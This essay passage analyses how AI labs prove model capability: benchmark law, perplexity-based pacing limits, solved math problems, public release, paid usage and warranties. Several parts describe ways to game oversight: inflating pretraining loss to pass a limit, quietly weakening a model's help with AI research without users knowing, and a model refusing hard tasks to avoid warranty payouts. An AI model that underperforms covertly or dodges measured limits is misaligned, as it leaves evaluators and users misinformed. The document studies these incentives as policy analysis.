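Leaving out a bad result is legally safer. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under the main securities antifraud rule, though they can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it omits. A lab is therefore probably safe if it never mentions a test it did badly on, but it might not be if it compares its best of eight attempts with a rival's single attempt without saying so.

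The Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising, has already acted on a claim much like a benchmark score. In 2025 it challenged Workado's advertising of a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text. According to the commission, Workado had built it to work only on academic writing. The commission ordered Workado to have reliable evidence for such claims in future but did not fine the company.

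None of these laws forbids training on the test task, because the resulting score is true. They mainly make it riskier to invent a score or hide an unfair comparison, which labs seem to do less often.

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, Sam Altman described the accord as an agreement to set standards and best practices for safety. Auditors hired for that purpose may never check the benchmark scores a lab publishes when it launches a model,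 and they will depend on fees from the companies they audit, as rating agencies do.

### When a lab wants a low score

If a high score triggers a restriction, a lab may want a low score rather than an inflated one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and promise not to cross each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

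Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × sum of log p

perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better predictions lower both numbers, so a limit of this kind sets a minimum. Labs measure the loss after pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, when it learns by trial and error.

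OpenAI published this loss for 13 models, measured on its own private code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the preceding years. Outsiders can't rerun the measurement because they have neither the code nor the unfinished models. Another lab's figures wouldn't be comparable, since the loss depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

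Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praises OpenAI for publishing its figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that loss misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, gives the figures that Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch's index.

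| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found a similar effect in open-weight models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best open models overall.

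Kaplan's second objection is that labs could easily make the loss look worse than it should. They could change how training winds down, add a second training goal, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. None of this need weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so 机器之心 puts the commercial cost at almost nothing. To get a lower score on a broad capability index, by contrast, a lab would have to sell a worse model or lie. (The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan considers riskier.)

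*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that can never write the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could still be extremely capable. A subtler version needs only a few tokens. Suppose a model's loss is 0.70 on a text of 10,000 tokens, and its developer makes it give 10 of them a probability of e^−100 each. The loss rises to about 0.80, but the model predicts the other 9,990 tokens as well as before.

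Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training the model a little more to bring out hidden ability. They still support the proposal because a flawed limit can be improved, but they note that Pachocki didn't say who would enforce it.

Kaplan's argument about cost is persuasive for a model's overall capability but weaker for narrow skills. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in its documentation that the model would be less effective at helping people develop leading AI models, and that users would not see when this happened. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the passage and reports Anthropic's estimate that the change affected 0.03% of developers. Anthropic apologized two days after the release, according to *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable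 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (The News International, 2026).

Anthropic disclosed the policy and said it wanted to avoid helping rival developers. But the case shows that a lab can weaken one of a model's skills without losing many sales. AI research is one of the abilities that Kaplan wants labs to track. An evaluator who measured that ability through the public version of Fable 5 might have got too low a score, even with secret questions and a cryptographic proof.

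An outside evaluator embedded in the lab could test the model without such restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to accepting these evaluators, according to 机器之心. They would have access similar to an employee's and could test the strongest models before release.

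## What other evidence would a weaker lab find costly to imitate?

Labs can also offer evidence that doesn't depend on a test score, such as a solved mathematical problem, a model that anyone can try, paying customers or a promise of compensation. Each works as a signal in Spence's sense only if outsiders can check it and a weaker lab would have to spend more money or effort on it than a stronger one.

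### Solving an open problem

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* (2026). The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, any two different points that are close enough together land on different spots. The conjecture held that this is also true of points any distance apart, so the map can always be reversed.

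The counterexample turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For the second point, the last line is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and the other two lines take only slightly longer.

Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. He thinks brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map, because about 1,300 terms of the determinant have to cancel and a map of this size has only a few hundred coefficients to adjust. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also confirmed the result, using the proof-checking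 program Isabelle.

Fable can't have memorized the answer, because nobody had written it down. Cook (2026) asked Claude about the conjecture shortly after the announcement, and Claude replied that no counterexample existed (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*). But this argument works only if the problem is truly open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

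A longer proof is harder to check by hand, but a computer can check it. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. One of the papers, 199 pages long, proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin sliver of the region where zeros might lie (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI supplied a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean, and an outsider has repeated the check. A skeptical reader only has to confirm that Lean checked the right theorem, whose statement is nine lines long.

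OpenAI said it had given its model about 4,000 math problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It published results on 9% of them, and Leech and colleagues report that it claims full solutions to 63% of those, or about 6% of the total. These figures give outsiders some information about the model's failure rate, although Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that they had none. Outsiders still don't know how OpenAI chose the problems.

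A long list of solutions is a much better signal than a single solution. Suppose each attempt at a problem costs $500, and a strong model solves 6% of problems while a weaker one solves 0.1%. The strong lab can attempt 4,000 problems for $2 million and solve 240. The weaker lab would need about $120 million to solve as many, but only $500,000 to solve one. A lab with tens of millions of dollars at stake could easily afford one famous result, provided its model had any chance of producing it.

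A correct proof also doesn't show how much people helped. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, and The Next Web quotes another mathematician warning that the solution took more than a one-line prompt. A weak lab could hire mathematicians and credit its model with their work. That would be a poor way to fake this result, which mathematicians had failed to find for 87 years, but it might work for a problem that few people had tried.

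The amount of computing used is also hard to judge. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Because the figure is per result, it may exclude the failed attempts, which were about ten times as numerous. The zeta proof didn't come from the usual procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing.

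Solved problems are least informative about everyday work. A model that fails on 94% of famous open problems is still impressive, but an accounting firm needs one that almost never fails on ordinary invoices. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas. Understanding them may take a while. When OpenAI released more proofs later that month, it described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and asked outside experts to organize the work of understanding them.

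### Letting people use the model

When a lab starts selling its model on the day it announces it, customers can test the lab's claim on their own work. This is riskier for a weaker lab because, if it exaggerates, users will find out within days, as they did with Llama 4, and may be slower to try its next model.

Free trials can distinguish stronger labs from weaker ones even if nobody publishes a test result. Suppose a month of free use costs a lab $20 in computing, and each user who then subscribes brings in $300 of profit. If 10% of users subscribe, the lab earns $30 per trial, for a net gain of $10. A lab with a worse model might get only 3% to subscribe, so it would earn $9 per trial, for a net loss of $11. The offer is therefore expensive for the weaker lab to imitate, unless investors cover the losses.

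Some free access is aimed at people who are especially good at finding a model's faults. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* offers 100,000 researchers free access to its leading models. OpenAI selects the institutions, but it would have trouble keeping that many scientists quiet about a disappointing model.

Open weights allow the most thorough checks. Anyone who downloads the model can rerun a test years later, train the model before testing it, or look for memorized answers, and the lab can't change the downloaded copy. However, releasing weights costs a stronger lab more, because it gives up more sales with an excellent model than a weaker lab does with a mediocre one. A lab may therefore keep its weights private because its model is good enough to sell.

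Outsiders can't run any of these checks on a withheld model. OpenAI's October proofs came from a model that nobody outside the company could use, so readers could confirm the mathematics but not how well the model wrote code or followed instructions. A lab can have good reasons to withhold a model. Anthropic once described Claude Mythos, the system behind Fable 5, as too capable to release, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) describes Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

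But holding a model back is a poor signal of its strength, because a weaker lab could also call its model too dangerous to release and would lose less revenue than a stronger lab. A lab that withholds a model for safety needs to offer other evidence that outsiders can check, such as proofs, or software flaws that the software's makers confirm and fix.

### Watching what customers pay for

Customers who pay for a model month after month have usually tested it on work they care about. A lab with a worse model can attract as many of them only by charging less or offering something else. Suppose businesses would pay $10 per task for the best model and $7 for a weaker one. To compete for them, the weaker lab has to charge $3 less per task, or $30 million less a year if it handles 10 million tasks annually.

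Outsiders could learn a lot from what customers pay, but they can't see it because list prices omit private discounts. A lab with patient investors can also sell below cost for years, so a customer's choice of the more expensive of two models is better evidence of quality than a choice of the cheaper one.

Revenue growth can be especially misleading when the whole market is growing. Trout and colleagues report that businesses' spending on leading AI models rose by more than 300% in 2025, so it more than quadrupled. A lab whose business sales tripled that year could announce rapid growth even though it had lost more than a quarter of its market share.

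Market share is also hard to interpret as evidence of model quality. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for over 80% of deployments. These providers may have the best models, but they may also benefit from being in software that companies already use. A company that has to buy through an approved cloud service may never compare all the alternatives.

The cost of switching also protects a lab that has fallen behind. Suppose a rival's model would be worth $1 million a year more to a bank, but moving to it would cost $2 million in new software and staff training. The bank won't switch unless it expects the advantage to last more than two years, and models change much faster than that. High retention may therefore reflect how good a model was when the customer signed up. OpenRouter's figures are less affected, because developers there can switch models easily.

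### Promising to pay for failures

A warranty makes a lab pay for its model's mistakes. Suppose a lab promises customers $100 for every failed task. The warranty costs the lab an average of $2 per task if its model fails 2% of the time, and $10 if it fails 10% of the time. If customers will pay $6 more per task for a model with this warranty, the more reliable lab gains $4 per task by offering it, while the less reliable lab would lose $4. At any extra payment between $2 and $10, only the more reliable lab profits from offering the warranty.

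Under a warranty, a lab pays customers whose tasks failed, so the money isn't wasted, unlike spending on education in Spence's model, where education doesn't make workers more productive. The warranty also covers customers' own tasks, so preparing a model for a public benchmark helps the lab only if it also improves the model's work on those tasks.

The size of the payment matters. With a payment of 10, the same promise would cost the two labs 0.2 and 1 per task, and a weaker lab might accept the difference as a marketing expense. With a payment well above the real harm, customers would profit from failures and might look for them. The lab also has to be able to pay. A startup with $5 million in the bank can promise $50 million in compensation because it would go bankrupt before paying most of it.

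The leading labs mostly don't offer such terms. They usually charge by the token whether or not the answer is right, and their standard contracts disclaim any warranty of accuracy. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims, but those promises don't cover how well a model performs.

Companies that build products on the models have gone further. Intercom launched its customer service agent Fin in 2023 at $0.99 for each conversation it resolved, with no charge for the rest. Charging only for successes is a weaker signal than a warranty, because the seller loses only its fee when the product fails. Say each attempt costs a seller $1 and each success earns $1.50. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time makes 47 cents per attempt and one that succeeds 90% of the time makes 35 cents, so both sellers will accept the terms. A seller loses money only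 if its agent succeeds less than 67% of the time.

The definition of success also matters. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Some customers who leave have given up rather than found their answer.

An insurer can make a promise more credible by backing it with its own money. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched insurance for AI failures with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. The insurance can pay out when a system's performance drops, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This protects the buyer against decline but is a weak signal of quality, because a chatbot that has always been 70% accurate might cost no more to insure.

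Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer companies billions of dollars of explicit coverage for AI agents by 2030. Most of the risk now falls under ordinary business policies that don't mention AI, so nobody has priced it, and some insurers have started to exclude it. Trout works for a company that specializes in AI insurance, and many of the coauthors work for insurers and brokers, so they would benefit from a larger market.

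Insurance premiums could eventually be a useful public signal, because an insurer that trusts an inflated score loses money. But Trout and colleagues recommend using evaluation scores to help set premiums, since AI changes too fast for past losses to be a good guide. Unless insurers run their own tests, errors in the scores will carry over into the premiums. Trout and colleagues also suggest excluding losses caused by failures at the company that supplies the underlying model, because one defect could affect thousands of policyholders at once. A low premium would then reflect how carefully a business uses a model more than how good the model is.

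### Which evidence is best, and how would labs game it?

The table ranks the four kinds of evidence by credibility, meaning how hard it is for a weaker lab to produce the same evidence without being caught.

| Evidence | Credibility | Coverage | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many solved open problems | Very high if a computer has checked the proofs | Narrow, mostly mathematics | Hours to days once the lab publishes |
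| Public release | High, and highest with open weights | Whatever users choose to try | Days to weeks |
| Warranties and insurance | High if the terms are public and someone can pay | The tasks in the contract | The promise counts at once, but payouts take months |
| Paid usage and price | Moderate | Very broad | Months to years |

For most buyers, public release is the most useful of these because it is nearly as credible as a proof and covers the work they need done. If it became the main signal, a lab could give its model plenty of computing power during launch week, when reviewers are watching, and cut back later. Customers can catch this by saving some of their own tasks and rerunning them every month.

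If labs competed mainly on solving open problems, they would look for ones that are open only because few people have tried them. They could also train models so heavily on formal mathematics that the results no longer reflected other skills. Marcus suspects such training may already explain OpenAI's October results. If outside mathematicians choose the problems, labs can't seek out neglected ones. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, describes First Proof, a set of ten research problems. The best model in June got six or seven right, and its failures on the rest were public. But ten problems make a small benchmark, so the scores are noisy.

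Usage would be the easiest of the four to inflate. A lab could give away credits and count the result as demand, or invest in a startup that spends the money on the lab's models.

If labs competed on warranties, they would have a reason to exploit how the contract defines failure. Suppose a model fails on 10% of tasks, all of them in the hardest fifth of the work, where it gets half the tasks wrong. If the lab makes the model refuse that fifth, its failure rate drops to zero and the lab pays nothing under the warranty, while the customer has to do the hardest work by hand. A contract can count refusals as failures, but the lab may then turn away customers whose work is hard.
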